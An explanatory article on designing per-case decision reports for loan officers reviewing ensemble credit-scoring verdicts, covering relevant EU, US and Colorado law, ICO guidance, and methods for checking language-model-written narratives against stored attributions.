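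The threshold removes this shortcut because the verdict is no longer a sum of the trees' separate contributions. Mixed ensembles are at least as hard to explain as their hardest type of component, so adding even one neural network to a few trees loses the guarantee. Stacking doesn't restore it. Bassan and colleagues note that their hardness results also apply to any meta-learner that can imitate a majority vote, including linear classifiers, trees and neural networks.

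## What the report should contain

To judge whether the rejection should stand, the loan officer needs to know how close the decision was, whether the classifiers agreed, how often they are wrong, and whether the facts that counted against the applicant are true. The report needs a field for each of these, and a few lines explaining how the bank reached its decision for anyone who asks later.

The applicant owes 18,400 euros, made two late payments in the past year and earns 31,000 euros a year. The baseline applicant owes 8,400 euros, has no late payments and earns 28,000 euros a year. Both want the bank's standard loan of 10,000 euros over four years.

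### The ten fields

| Field | The officer's question | Answer for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and threshold | What did the system decide, and by what rule? | Reject: 0.514, with rejection from 0.5 |
| Margin | How close was it? | 0.014 |
| Component verdicts and error rates | Did the classifiers agree, and how often are they wrong? | A rejects, B and C accept |
| Merged reasons | What raised the score most? | Late payments, then debts |
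| Conflicting reasons | Which facts pushed the classifiers in opposite directions? | Income |
| Counterfactual | What would have reversed the decision? | One late payment instead of two |
| Missing or unusual data | Are the facts right and complete? | The applicant disputes one late payment |
| Limits | What does the system leave out? | Savings, job, reasons for paying late |
| Versions and log | Could someone reproduce the decision? | Version and record numbers |
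| Reviewer's reasons | Why did the officer uphold or overturn it? | The officer fills this in |

Error rates need the most care, because a bank can report them in misleading ways. Suppose this bank tested its system on 10,000 past loans, 1,200 of which defaulted. The table shows how often each verdict was wrong, first for all the loans, then for those with the same verdict as this application, and then for those with a similar score.

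| | All loans | Same verdict | Similar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.62, reject) | 10.0% | 40% | 38% (46 of 120) |
| B (0.48, accept) | 11.1% | 7.7% | 47% (99 of 210) |
| C (0.30, accept) | 11.5% | 8.4% | 30% (120 of 400) |
| Ensemble (0.514, reject) | 9.7% | 38% | 49% (69 of 140) |

A program that accepted everybody would be wrong about only 12% of these loans, so the first column is weak evidence that the system is reliable. The second column is more useful for A, since it shows that four in ten of the people A would have rejected repaid. It is misleading for B, because most of B's acceptances had scores far below 0.48, and including them obscures how uncertain B is about this applicant. The report should print the last column, which shows the officer that the system's rejection would have been wrong for nearly half of the past borrowers who scored about the same as this applicant.

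The report should also say that these figures cover only applicants to whom the bank granted a loan.

The report should give the baseline in the same field as the merged reasons. It also needs a rule for when to print conflicting reasons, because classifiers nearly always disagree slightly about something. One rule is to total, for each feature, the contributions that raise the score and those that lower it, and to print the conflict if the smaller total exceeds the margin. For income, the smaller total is B's 0.030, which exceeds the margin of 0.014, so the report includes the conflict. For debts, it is C's 0.010, which is below the margin, so the report omits it. This rule includes more conflicts when the decision is close, which is when they matter most.

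The classifiers disagree about income, and B's result is the unexpected one. The applicant earns more than the baseline applicant, and most lenders would expect a higher income to reduce the risk.

A useful counterfactual for the applicant is that reducing their debts to 17,000 euros would lower the combined score to 0.494. The officer wants to know whether a doubtful fact decided the case. The applicant disputes one of the two late payments, so the software should rerun the system without it. The score then falls to 0.437, and the system accepts the application. The review therefore depends largely on the disputed late payment, which the officer can check with the company that reported it.

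The report should list doubtful data, including missing values and whatever the software substituted for them, unverified or disputed facts, and values unlike those in the training data. A simple range check can catch a monthly income entered as annual income on a loan application, because almost no past borrower earned so little in a year.

The report should be just as concrete about the system's limits. For example, if the system ignores savings, the report should include that fact so the officer knows to look at the bank statements. A general warning that the system can make mistakes applies to every case and doesn't help her decide what to check.

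In her entry, the officer should record what she decided, which evidence she consulted outside the report, and why. "Agree with system" is not enough, because she could write it without opening the file. Her reasons are also useful later, because when she overturns a rejection, the bank grants the loan and learns whether the applicant repays. Over time, these loans give the bank some evidence about its wrong rejections, but only for the kinds of applicants whose rejections officers choose to overturn.

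### What the law gives the applicant

Legislators have mostly thought about the person who receives the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A bank, for example, may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract or if the applicant explicitly consents, but the applicant can then demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15 also entitles the applicant to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

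A bank that relies on an officer's signature to keep its decisions outside Article 22 is taking a risk. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The case concerned a score bought from another company, but an officer who nearly always follows her own bank's score is in a similar position.

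In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court explained what information Article 15 requires. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation would be enough. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be sufficient. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

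Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives a person seriously affected by a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems the right to ask for an explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated. Credit scoring is on the list of high-risk uses.

American law is more specific about the reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to state the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant how to obtain them. Citing internal policy or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender scored, and that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. To find the reasons, a lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor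 with the average among applicants who only just qualified, or among all applicants. Because lenders can choose either baseline, two of them could lawfully give different reasons for the same score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in circulars from 2022 and 2023. Under the circulars, a lender cannot justify vague reasons by claiming that its model is too opaque to explain, or choose the closest item on a sample form if that item doesn't describe the real reason. The circulars are non-binding guidance, and the bureau can withdraw such documents without changing the regulation, as it did with 67 of them in May 2025. A lender is safer relying on Regulation B itself, which requires specific and accurate reasons whatever kind of model produced the score.

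The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will soon require a company whose automated system materially influenced an adverse decision to send a notice within 30 days describing the decision and the system's part in it in plain language. The company must also explain how the person can ask for more information, correct wrong data and request a human review. The right to correction covers facts but not scores or predictions, so an applicant could have a false late payment removed but could not dispute the 0.514 directly. A lender doesn't need to send a second notice if its federal notice covers what Colorado requires. The Act applies to loans but exempts fraud prevention and identity verification, so many blocked payments and rejected identity documents fall outside it.

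The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require companies to give specific reasons for a decision. A company could cite "credit score and length of employment", but a reference to its internal standards would not be enough. If a risk score was among the main reasons, the company would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. The draft gives the example of a tenant who pays a higher deposit because of a score of 82 out of 100. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act* (2026), a company that could not accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach. The federal circulars take much the same position. The department revised the draft in October, so its examples indicate the regulator's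 thinking but do not replace the adopted wording.

For the invented loan, a notice naming late payments and existing debts would largely meet the American and Colorado standards for giving reasons. But it would be of little use to the officer, because it omits that the decision was close, that two of three classifiers would have accepted, and that one of the late payments is in dispute.

### What the law gives the reviewer

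Colorado's Act comes closest to prescribing a decision report. It defines a meaningful human review as one in which a trained person has the authority to change the decision, considers the available primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must have enough information to understand the output's intended use, material limitations, categories of input data and principal factors. The Act allows source code and model weights to stay secret.

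These requirements correspond to the fields for merged reasons and limits, and partly to those for data. "Primary evidence" means that the officer must look at documents such as payslips as well as the report. The definition doesn't mention the margin, error rates or disagreement among components, so a bank could comply and still leave out the fields that would make the officer doubt a close decision.

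The August draft went further. According to the law firm Seyfarth's summary, the reviewer should be able to work without help from automated decision technology and, where feasible, should be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. This may have created a problem for decision reports, because the reviewer can't understand the principal factors without seeing something the system produced. However, the Act itself exempts tools that a person uses solely to organise or present information for human review. A report that sets out the facts and the existing verdict arguably qualifies, though it probably wouldn't if it also made a new recommendation on whether to uphold the verdict.

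California's new regulations set a similar standard indirectly. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they cover only systems that make significant decisions without human involvement. Involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A Californian bank therefore has a reason to give its officers a usable report, because without one its system is more likely to fall under the regulations.

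Several articles of the AI Act address what a reviewer needs. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and how to interpret the output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and override it. Article 26 requires the company using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the logs for at least six months. None of these articles requires a document about each case, though it is hard to see how an officer could interpret an individual score without one.

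| Legal source | Whom it serves | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | Applicant | In force |
| AI Act Articles 12 to 14 and 26 | Mainly reviewer and auditor | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| AI Act Article 86 | Applicant | Tied to the high-risk classification |
| Regulation B | Applicant | In force |
| Colorado notice and correction | Applicant | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
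| Colorado human review | Reviewer, at the applicant's request | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force in July 2026. For high-risk AI in regulated products, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so lawyers may disagree about whether applicants can already invoke it.

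Colorado adopted its detailed rules on 19 November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). They let a company refuse a human review that would not be commercially reasonable if it supports the refusal with specific evidence. The Act's enforcement date is uncertain because the AI company xAI is challenging the Act in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the Act, and that the attorney general cannot enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that motion. The Act requires companies to keep their records for at least three years, so a bank that waits for the ruling before it starts logging may later be unable to show how it made its early decisions.

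### Six types of explanation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, has published the best-known checklist for explaining automated decisions. *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation and separates process (how the organisation designed and governs the system) from outcome (what happened in a particular decision).

| Type | Process | Outcome |
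|---|---|---|
| Rationale | How the organisation made the system explainable | Which factors produced this result, in plain language |
| Responsibility | Who answers for each stage | Whom to ask for a human review, and what happens next |
| Data | How the organisation collected and checked its training data | Which data it used about this person, and from where |
| Fairness | How it tested for bias | How the system treated similar people |
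| Safety and performance | How it measures accuracy and reliability | Whether the system ran reliably this time, with its test results |
| Impact | How it assessed effects on people and society | What the decision means for this person |

The split between outcome and process helps sort the material. A decision report is mostly about outcome, and much of the process column belongs in documentation that the officer reads once, during training. If every report included the same paragraph about bias testing, she would learn to skip it.

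Error rates are an exception because they describe the system over many cases, but the officer needs them to judge this one. The ICO accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee accuracy for an individual, and asks it to show its test results alongside the output, with a clear indication of uncertainty. One of the ICO's examples mistakenly recommends maximising precision to reduce false negatives. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, so it falls when there are more false positives. If "positive" means default, a bank that followed the example would be guarding against refusing good customers while believing it was catching more defaults.

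Fairness is hard to assess in a report on one case. The ICO suggests checking whether someone with similar characteristics but a different gender or ethnicity would have received the same decision. The officer needs to know if the decision would have been different. She learns little if it would have been the same, because the system could still disadvantage a group through features correlated with gender or ethnicity, which is for the auditor to check.

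The larger difficulty is that the ICO sees an explanation mainly as a way to justify the result to the person it affects, while an officer also needs the evidence against the result. A report on the invented loan could include all six types of explanation without mentioning the margin of 0.014 or B's odd treatment of income. The ICO does ask organisations to train staff to understand statistical uncertainty and to avoid both over-reliance and excessive distrust, but it doesn't make these points part of the report on each case.

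The guidance is also no longer a reliable statement of UK law. It relies on the GDPR's earlier rules on automated decisions, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced in the UK, and the ICO put the guidance under review as a result. The six types don't depend on the wording of those rules, so they remain a reasonable checklist for what to collect. A bank should consult the new Act for the current rights.

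### A short first page

A report that gives all ten fields in full, with attributions for every component, the stored inputs and the test results, could easily run to 2,400 words. At 240 words a minute, that takes ten minutes to read. An officer with thirty files a day would spend five hours reading reports and have little time left for payslips. One-page reports of 400 words would take her 50 minutes a day.

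*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2019), a consultation draft from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute, recommends putting the most relevant explanations in a first layer and the others in a second one that the reader can easily open. In most cases, the first layer would cover rationale and responsibility. This suits an applicant, who wants to know why the bank refused and whom to contact. The officer is the contact, so her first layer can show doubtful data and error rates instead of responsibility.

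Someone has to choose what goes on a short page, and a bank that is proud of its system may put the awkward facts in the second layer, which busy officers will rarely open. But a long report can hide those facts just as well, even if nobody intends it to, and Xuan and colleagues found in tests of dashboards that additional explanations don't reliably correct misunderstandings.

A better safeguard is a fixed rule that the first page must include whatever could change the officer's verdict or tell her what to check. This covers the margin, the split among the classifiers and the disputed late payment, but not the separate attributions for late payments, because all three classifiers agree about them. Experiments are needed to determine whether showing a split improves officers' verdicts, but a bank that omits the split has decided the question without testing it.

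The fields should also appear in the same order every time, even when there is nothing to report. If the conflict field disappears whenever the classifiers agree, an officer can't tell agreement from a software fault. The entry "No conflict large enough to change the decision" takes her two or three seconds to read.

The order of the contents also matters, because some officers will stop reading early. The decision and margin have to come first so that the rest makes sense. The disputed fact should come next, before the reasons, because one of the reasons may be false. Versions can go at the end, in a single line that refers auditors to the full record.

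### The finished report on the loan

**Decision report: application 4417, standard personal loan**

| Field | Finding |
|---|---|
| Decision | Reject. The combined risk score is 0.514, and the system rejects at 0.5 or above. |
| Margin | Very close: 0.014 above the threshold. Of 140 past borrowers with scores from 0.50 to 0.55, 69 repaid. |
| Check first | The applicant disputes one of the two late payments. Without it, the score would be 0.437 and the system would accept. |
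| Other data | The income comes from the application form. Nobody has compared it with payslips. No values are missing or outside the usual range. |
| Classifier A (weight 0.5) | 0.62, reject. Of 120 past borrowers with similar scores, 46 repaid. |
| Classifier B (weight 0.3) | 0.48, accept. Of 210 past borrowers with similar scores, 99 defaulted. |
| Classifier C (weight 0.2) | 0.30, accept. Of 400 past borrowers with similar scores, 120 defaulted. |
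| Main reasons for the score | Two late payments (+0.154) and debts of 18,400 euros (+0.145). Income of 31,000 euros made almost no difference overall (−0.005). The comparison is with an applicant who scores 0.22, has no late payments, owes 8,400 euros and earns 28,000 euros. |
| Conflict | Income raised the score through B (+0.030) and lowered it through A and C (−0.035 together). Without B's contribution, the system would have accepted. |
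| What the applicant could change | With debts of 17,000 euros and everything else the same, the score would be 0.494 and the system would accept. |
| Limits | The system ignores savings, type of employment and the reasons for late payments. The past borrowers above are all people to whom the bank granted a loan, so the figures may not hold for applicants it usually refuses. |
| Record | System 3.2; classifiers A 5.1, B 2.4, C 1.8. Full inputs, unrounded scores and attributions: record 4417-1. |
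| Officer's decision | Uphold / overturn / request documents: ________ |
| Evidence consulted | ________ |
| Reasons, in your own words | ________ |
| Name and date | ________ |

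## Writing the report in words and checking it

The report on application 4417 consists mostly of short phrases around stored numbers. Software can write such phrases by filling in templates. A bank can also have a language model use the numbers to write the reasons as a narrative. The narrative reads better but may not match the numbers.

### Templates and decision records

A template is a sentence with gaps. One is enough for the main reasons behind the loan decision:

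[Feature] of [value] [raised / lowered] the risk score by [amount].

With the merged attributions, the software produces "Debts of 18,400 euros raised the risk score by 0.145." It picks "raised" or "lowered" from the sign of the attribution, so the sentence can't contradict the number.

The number itself can still be wrong. If classifier C returned the probability of repayment instead of default and an engineer forgot to convert it, every report would give C's reasons the wrong way round. If an applicant left the income field empty and the software filled in the average, the template would print that average as the applicant's income. Because faults like these affect every report of the same kind until somebody notices, a handful of well-chosen test applications will usually expose them.

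Templates also cover only what their writer planned for. For example, the field for conflicting reasons needs its own sentence and a rule for when to print it.

Explainability-by-design starts while engineers are still building the decision system. They first list the questions that readers will ask. They then make the system log, with each decision, the facts needed to answer those questions, such as which data it used, where each item came from and which component processed it. Templates turn this record into sentences. For the loan, they could produce "A credit agency reported the second late payment. The applicant disputes it. The system counted it in full." No attribution contains these facts, and the officer needs them more than she needs more precise attribution scores.

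A decision record can't explain why classifier A treats late payments as such a large risk, because it covers the procedure and not the classifier's internal calculation. It also omits anything the designers didn't think to log. A bank therefore needs the record and the attributions, and templates can draw on both.

A language model can write sentences that no template covers. For example, it could explain that the applicant's income is slightly higher than the comparison applicant's but doesn't make up for the late payments and debts. However, nothing guarantees that its text will agree with the data in the prompt. It may reverse a direction, misstate a figure, present the second reason as the first, or add a cause that no classifier computed, such as poor budgeting. These errors depend on the case, so the next narrative may be wrong even after a hundred correct ones.

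### A credit narrative that reversed its evidence

Pratama and Tseng audited a narrative of this kind, written for their stacked system of five components and a neural meta-learner. On 6,517 test applications, the system had an AUC of 0.954 and the random forest had an AUC of 0.940. At the chosen thresholds, the system wrongly flagged 40 good borrowers, compared with 44 for the forest.

The researchers explained the whole system with SHAP for 100 applicants and with LIME for 50. They rescaled the results of both methods to a common range and averaged them. They then gave the four features with the largest averages to Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that Microsoft released in 2023.

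Averaging SHAP and LIME is reasonable only if the two methods broadly agree. Across the explained applicants, their lists of the ten most important features had eight in common. The rank correlation for those eight was only 0.43, with 20 of the 28 possible pairs in the same order and eight in the opposite order. With so few features, that much agreement could easily be chance (p = 0.18). The methods' top-three lists shared only one feature. LIME's most important feature, owning a home, was eleventh under SHAP.

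The rescaling distorts the results further, because it sets each method's weakest feature to 0 and its strongest to 1. For the invented loan, the sizes of the merged attributions are 0.154, 0.145 and 0.005, which would become 1, 0.94 and 0. The rescaled values would no longer add up to a change in the score, and the weakest feature would get 0 even if its effect were substantial. Pratama and Tseng suggest combining the two methods' sets of important features instead of their scores.

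Keeping only four features also loses information. On average, those four accounted for 72% of an applicant's total attribution, so the language model did not receive the features behind the other 28%.

The prompt gave Phi-2 the default probability, a risk band, the applicant's profile, and the four features with their directions and amounts. It also listed the features that mattered most overall. It specified two or three sentences giving the key factors, a comparison with typical patterns and a recommendation. Phi-2 always output the most probable next word, so the same prompt would produce the same text each time.

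The audited applicant was 34, rented a home, earned 92,000 dollars a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The system put the probability of default at 94%. Phi-2's text attributed the high risk to age, income and home ownership status, and added that the venture purpose increased it further. Renting had raised the score, but the attributions for age (−0.009), income (−0.057) and the venture purpose (−0.072) were all negative, so three of the four checkable claims got the direction wrong. The text didn't mention the size of the loan, although its attribution of +0.330 was about three times the next largest.

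Pratama and Tseng conclude that constraints in the prompt are not enough to keep a narrative accurate. The case supports this, but the constraints were weaker than they describe. They write that the prompt required at least three named features and ruled out numerals, but their published template contains neither instruction. The template also includes an instruction to compare with typical patterns, but no typical values. Given this template, Phi-2 generated an unsupported claim that the applicant resembled other high-risk cases in income and home ownership, and it produced five sentences instead of two or three.

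The cause of the reversals is uncertain. Pratama and Tseng suggest that the language model's general associations about credit (for example, that venture lending is speculative, young borrowers are risky and a high income is good) overrode the evidence. This could explain the errors about the venture purpose and perhaps age, but not the error about income, because treating a high income as good would have given the correct direction. A simpler explanation is that Phi-2 had to justify a "high" risk and used whatever was in the profile as a reason.

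They also point out that the sign of income's attribution varied a great deal, with the more common sign appearing for only 53 of the 100 applicants. But this compares different people, and a good model may count the same income against a large loan and in favor of a small one. To check whether the sign is reliable for one applicant, the bank would have to run the explanation engine several times on that application.

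This single worked example, which came with the software, shows that a fluent text can contradict evidence stated in the prompt, but it can't show how often such narratives are wrong. Phi-2 was also small and about three years old.

### How accurate newer models are

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* gives error rates for five newer language models. The researchers trained random forests on four public datasets, covering German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese students, and American law school applicants. They took 100 people who had received an unfavourable decision from each dataset. Every prompt contained the person's profile, the averages among accepted people, the three features with the largest SHAP values, and an explanation of what a SHAP value means.

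Another language model then extracted the claims from each narrative without seeing the correct answers, and software compared them with the prompt. The accuracy of values, signs and ranks follows the same formula:

accuracy = correct claims / (features scored − features without such a claim)

If a narrative gives the direction of two features out of three and gets one wrong, its sign accuracy is 50%. Leaving something out doesn't reduce the score, so the researchers measured omissions separately. Omissions were rare, as all five models mentioned at least 94% of the main features on average.

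| Language model | Values | Signs | Ranks | Signs, German loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |

All the models copied values fairly well, but the two small ones often got directions wrong. Even with 92.7% of directions correct, about one in five of GPT-4.1's loan narratives would contain a reversed reason if the errors were independent, because each narrative covers three features.

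In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a favourable feature as a reason for the unfavourable decision. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods. Several values in the German loan data sound bad but lowered the predicted risk, including having no checking account and having a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these values correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 to 94% of cases. Phi-2's errors about income and the venture purpose fit the same pattern.

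Plausible falsehoods can affect some social groups more than others even when the group label doesn't cause them. Among the Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in the person's favour, but GPT-4o mini's reports had it counting against them in 37 of 39 cases. This much experience was more common among women (53%) than men (26%), so the reports gave the correct direction for the most important feature to only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Younger employees had the same disadvantage. Changing only their stated age to an older one moved accuracy from 34% to 32%, which suggests that the errors came from the work experience and not from the age label.

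Some errors arose because the main features didn't support the decision. For a third of the students, all three main features pointed towards passing. The threshold for remedial classes was a 10% risk of failing, so even a student with several strengths could exceed it. Mistral Large and Ministral 14B then made up weaknesses, such as past difficulties for students who had never failed a class. A bank could have the same problem if its attributions measure the distance from a baseline applicant but the narrative has to explain why the score crossed the threshold.

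Accurate narratives can also be unequal across groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a statement that race and gender had played no part in the decision to 38% of narratives for non-white law school applicants, compared with 12% for white applicants. These statements took up part of a 250-word limit. Non-white applicants' narratives included 15% of the less important features on average, compared with 28% when the prompt left out race, gender and similar attributes.

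Withholding the attributes largely removed this second kind of inequality but not the plausible falsehoods, and it made one of them more common. GPT-4o mini sometimes replaced an employee's actual record of outside job offers with the most common value among accepted employees. It did so in 20 of 38 cases when the prompt left out the attributes, compared with six when the prompt included them.

For the two best models, accuracy did not differ significantly between groups. This suggests that a better language model solves much of the problem, but the comparison with Phi-2 doesn't isolate the effect of model size, because the prompts were also more informative than Pratama and Tseng's and covered three features instead of four. The researchers used only one prompt design and generated each narrative once, so a bank should measure the error rates of its own prompt on its own cases. Its test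 set should include values that sound bad but lower the risk, and rejections whose main features are favourable.

### Keeping the explanation separate from the verdict

A language model that both decides and explains could change its decision while writing the explanation. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (Kong, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by using two separate calls to the same model, GPT-4o. The system examines messages between industrial devices, such as those that control a power grid. Software reduces each message to a short string with six fields, including its direction, length and the time since the previous message. In the first call, GPT-4o labels the string "normal" or "critical". The system uses this single classifier rather than an ensemble, and it was about 98% accurate on two public datasets.

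The second call receives the string and the label but can't change the label. It returns evidence copied word for word from the string, the types of risk involved, and one edit that should reverse the label. Because the evidence is copied, a simple text search can confirm that it appears in the string. A bank could likewise require the exact field name and value for every reason in a loan narrative.

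Because the label is fixed, the second call cannot change the decision, but it will produce a justification whether the label is right or wrong. Kong and colleagues therefore run the classifier again to test whether the evidence affects its answer. They describe the result as an audit signal, not a full explanation for people.

In *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026) also write the explanation after the decision, but for a system with several components that decides whether diplomatic cables are sensitive. The main classifier combines two text models and reads the beginning and end of each document. A separate component scores the whole document using its vocabulary and its similarity to known examples. If this component and the main classifier disagree about a long document, a small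 language model examines the conflict and can overrule the main classifier.

The explanation agent collects keywords, LIME results and SHAP results for the final label. It passes them, with the document and the label, to another small language model, Phi-3-mini, which writes a justification. Since the prompt includes the whole document, the model could also take reasons directly from the text, whether or not they influenced the classifier.

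The agent, Phi-3-mini, receives only the document and the final label, so its justification leaves out any disagreement between the components, which a reviewer would want to know about. Across 16,000 documents, the step that resolves disagreements corrected 90 errors and introduced six. In those six cases, the agent would receive the wrong label with no indication that the main classifier had been right. The classifier's confidence wouldn't help much, because it was usually high for both correct and incorrect labels.

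Zainab and colleagues demonstrated the explanations on only ten documents, partly because each one required hundreds of runs of the classifier. They haven't measured whether the explanations match the classifier or help reviewers.

The writer has much more power in Cisco's system for diagnosing Wi-Fi faults, described in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026). A language model analyses a recording of network messages three times and produces three possible diagnoses each time. A model from another company adds its own. A stronger model then reconciles the best candidates by comparing them with the recording and with a human expert's notes.

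The reconciling model writes a new diagnosis and a structured review. The review sets out what the expert claimed, what the recording shows, what follows from it and which questions remain open. It ends with a suggested verdict (approve, revise, reject or uncertain), which helps determine whether a person looks at the case. Much of this format would suit a loan report, because it puts each claim next to the evidence for it.

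Henry and colleagues tested the system on 104 pairs of recordings and expert reviews. They scored the messages cited as evidence in each diagnosis, using a weighted F1 score that counts the decisive messages five times as much as the others.

| Method | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Human expert's notes | 0.871 |
| One diagnosis | 0.912 |
| Nine diagnoses and a majority vote | 0.842 |
| Full system with reconciliation | 0.957 |
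| One diagnosis with reconciliation | 0.964 |

Voting made the results worse because the language model tended to choose cautious diagnoses. The voted ensemble missed half of the faults, while a single diagnosis missed 21%. Reconciliation recovered much of the lost evidence, but the ensemble contributed little, since a single diagnosis with reconciliation did slightly better than the full system.

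The benefit of reconciliation is probably smaller than the table suggests. The reference answers came from the same two models used for the drafts and the reconciliation. The reconciling model also received the expert's notes, while the single and voted diagnoses were made without them. Every recording contained a real fault, so the test doesn't measure how often the system reports a fault that isn't there.

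The F1 also measures only the evidence the model cites, not its verdict. For six of the 22 faults that the single diagnosis missed, the score was perfect because the model had cited exactly the right messages, but it still concluded that there was no fault or too little evidence of one. A bank that checks only the reasons in a narrative could miss the same kind of error.

The language model's confidence score didn't help find mistakes, since it was exactly 0.95 in 71% of the drafts. Henry and colleagues replaced it with a score based on whether the cited messages exist, whether the three runs agree and whether the two models agree. This score didn't predict errors in the final diagnoses either. All its values were below 0.70, the minimum for automatic acceptance, so the published rule would have sent every case to a person.

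### Checking names, values, signs and ranks

Pratama and Tseng recommend checking that each narrative the language model writes names only features that were supplied, gets their directions right, and mentions the strongest feature. These checks don't cover values or ranks, which were measured in the study of newer models, so a bank can combine the two sets of checks.

The software first needs a list of the claims in the text. Each entry should give the feature, its value, its direction, its rank, and whether the claim concerns the whole system or one classifier. Checking the list takes only simple comparisons, but extracting it from free prose is harder and usually requires another language model. In the study of newer models, the extraction was completely correct for 94 of the 100 narratives that the researchers inspected. Most extraction errors will make a correct sentence look wrong,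 so the bank loses a good narrative. A claim that the extraction misses is more dangerous because the software never checks it.

The software can then work through the list in this order:

1. Match every named fact to a field in the record, and every stated reason to a feature with an attribution.
2. Compare each value and its unit with the stored input.
3. Compare each direction with the sign of the attribution. If the attribution is close to zero, allow only wording such as "made almost no difference".
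4. Check that the order of the reasons matches the size of their attributions, wherever the text presents them in order of importance.
5. Check that the strongest reason is present, along with the margin, any disputed fact and any conflict that the first page must contain.
6. Remove claims that have no counterpart in the record, such as guesses about the applicant's habits or comparisons with "typical" customers.

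If the text fails the checks, the software can ask for one new version and, if that also fails, use templates instead. It shouldn't keep generating versions until one passes, because with enough attempts it will produce a text whose errors the checks can't detect.

Suppose a language model writes this sentence about the invented loan:

"The main reasons for the rejection were two late payments, debts of 18,400 euros and a low income of 31,000 euros."

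The three features are in the record, the values are correct, and the order matches the attributions of 0.154, 0.145 and −0.005 by size. The sentence passes every check on names, values and ranks. For the sign check, the software records the claimed direction as d, which is +1 for a reason that raised the risk and −1 for one that lowered it. The claim is consistent with the attribution φ if

d × φ > 0

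The sentence presents income as a reason for rejection, so d is +1. The product is +1 × (−0.005) = −0.005, and the sentence fails because income slightly lowered the combined score. Calling it "low" is also misleading, since the comparison applicant earns 28,000 euros. This is a typical plausible falsehood, because low income is a common reason for refusing a loan.

However, the sentence "Classifier B counted the applicant's income against them" is true, because B's own attribution for income is +0.10 and the product is therefore positive. If the software compared this sentence with the merged attribution of −0.005, it would reject a correct statement about the conflict that the officer most needs to see. The list therefore has to show which output each claim concerns.

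These checks only compare the text with the record. A sentence about two late payments will pass if the record lists both, even if one of them never happened. A narrative can also match the record completely and still omit relevant information. In Pratama and Tseng's system, an earlier default had almost no attribution of its own because the loan grade already reflected the applicant's credit history. A narrative that mentioned the grade but not the default would pass every check, but the applicant would learn little about why their grade was poor.

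### Sufficiency and necessity tests

The sign check assumes that the attributions are right. Kong and colleagues test the cited evidence more directly by rerunning the classifier, once with only that evidence (the sufficiency test) and once without it (the necessity test).

Let x be the original case, E the cited evidence, x_E the case with only that evidence, and x∖E the case without it. The verdict is y, the classifier's confidence is s, and ε is a tolerance. The evidence passes the sufficiency test if

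y(x_E) = y(x) and s(x_E) ≥ s(x) − ε

and the necessity test if

y(x∖E) ≠ y(x) or s(x) − s(x∖E) ≥ ε

A larger ε makes the sufficiency test easier and the necessity test harder. With ε at zero, evidence would pass the necessity test even if removing it had no effect. Kong and colleagues treat changes of verdict as the main result because the language model's confidence is self-reported and uncalibrated. They also test the suggested edit by applying it and checking whether the label changes. Their results indicate that the cited evidence often mattered to the model's own predictions.

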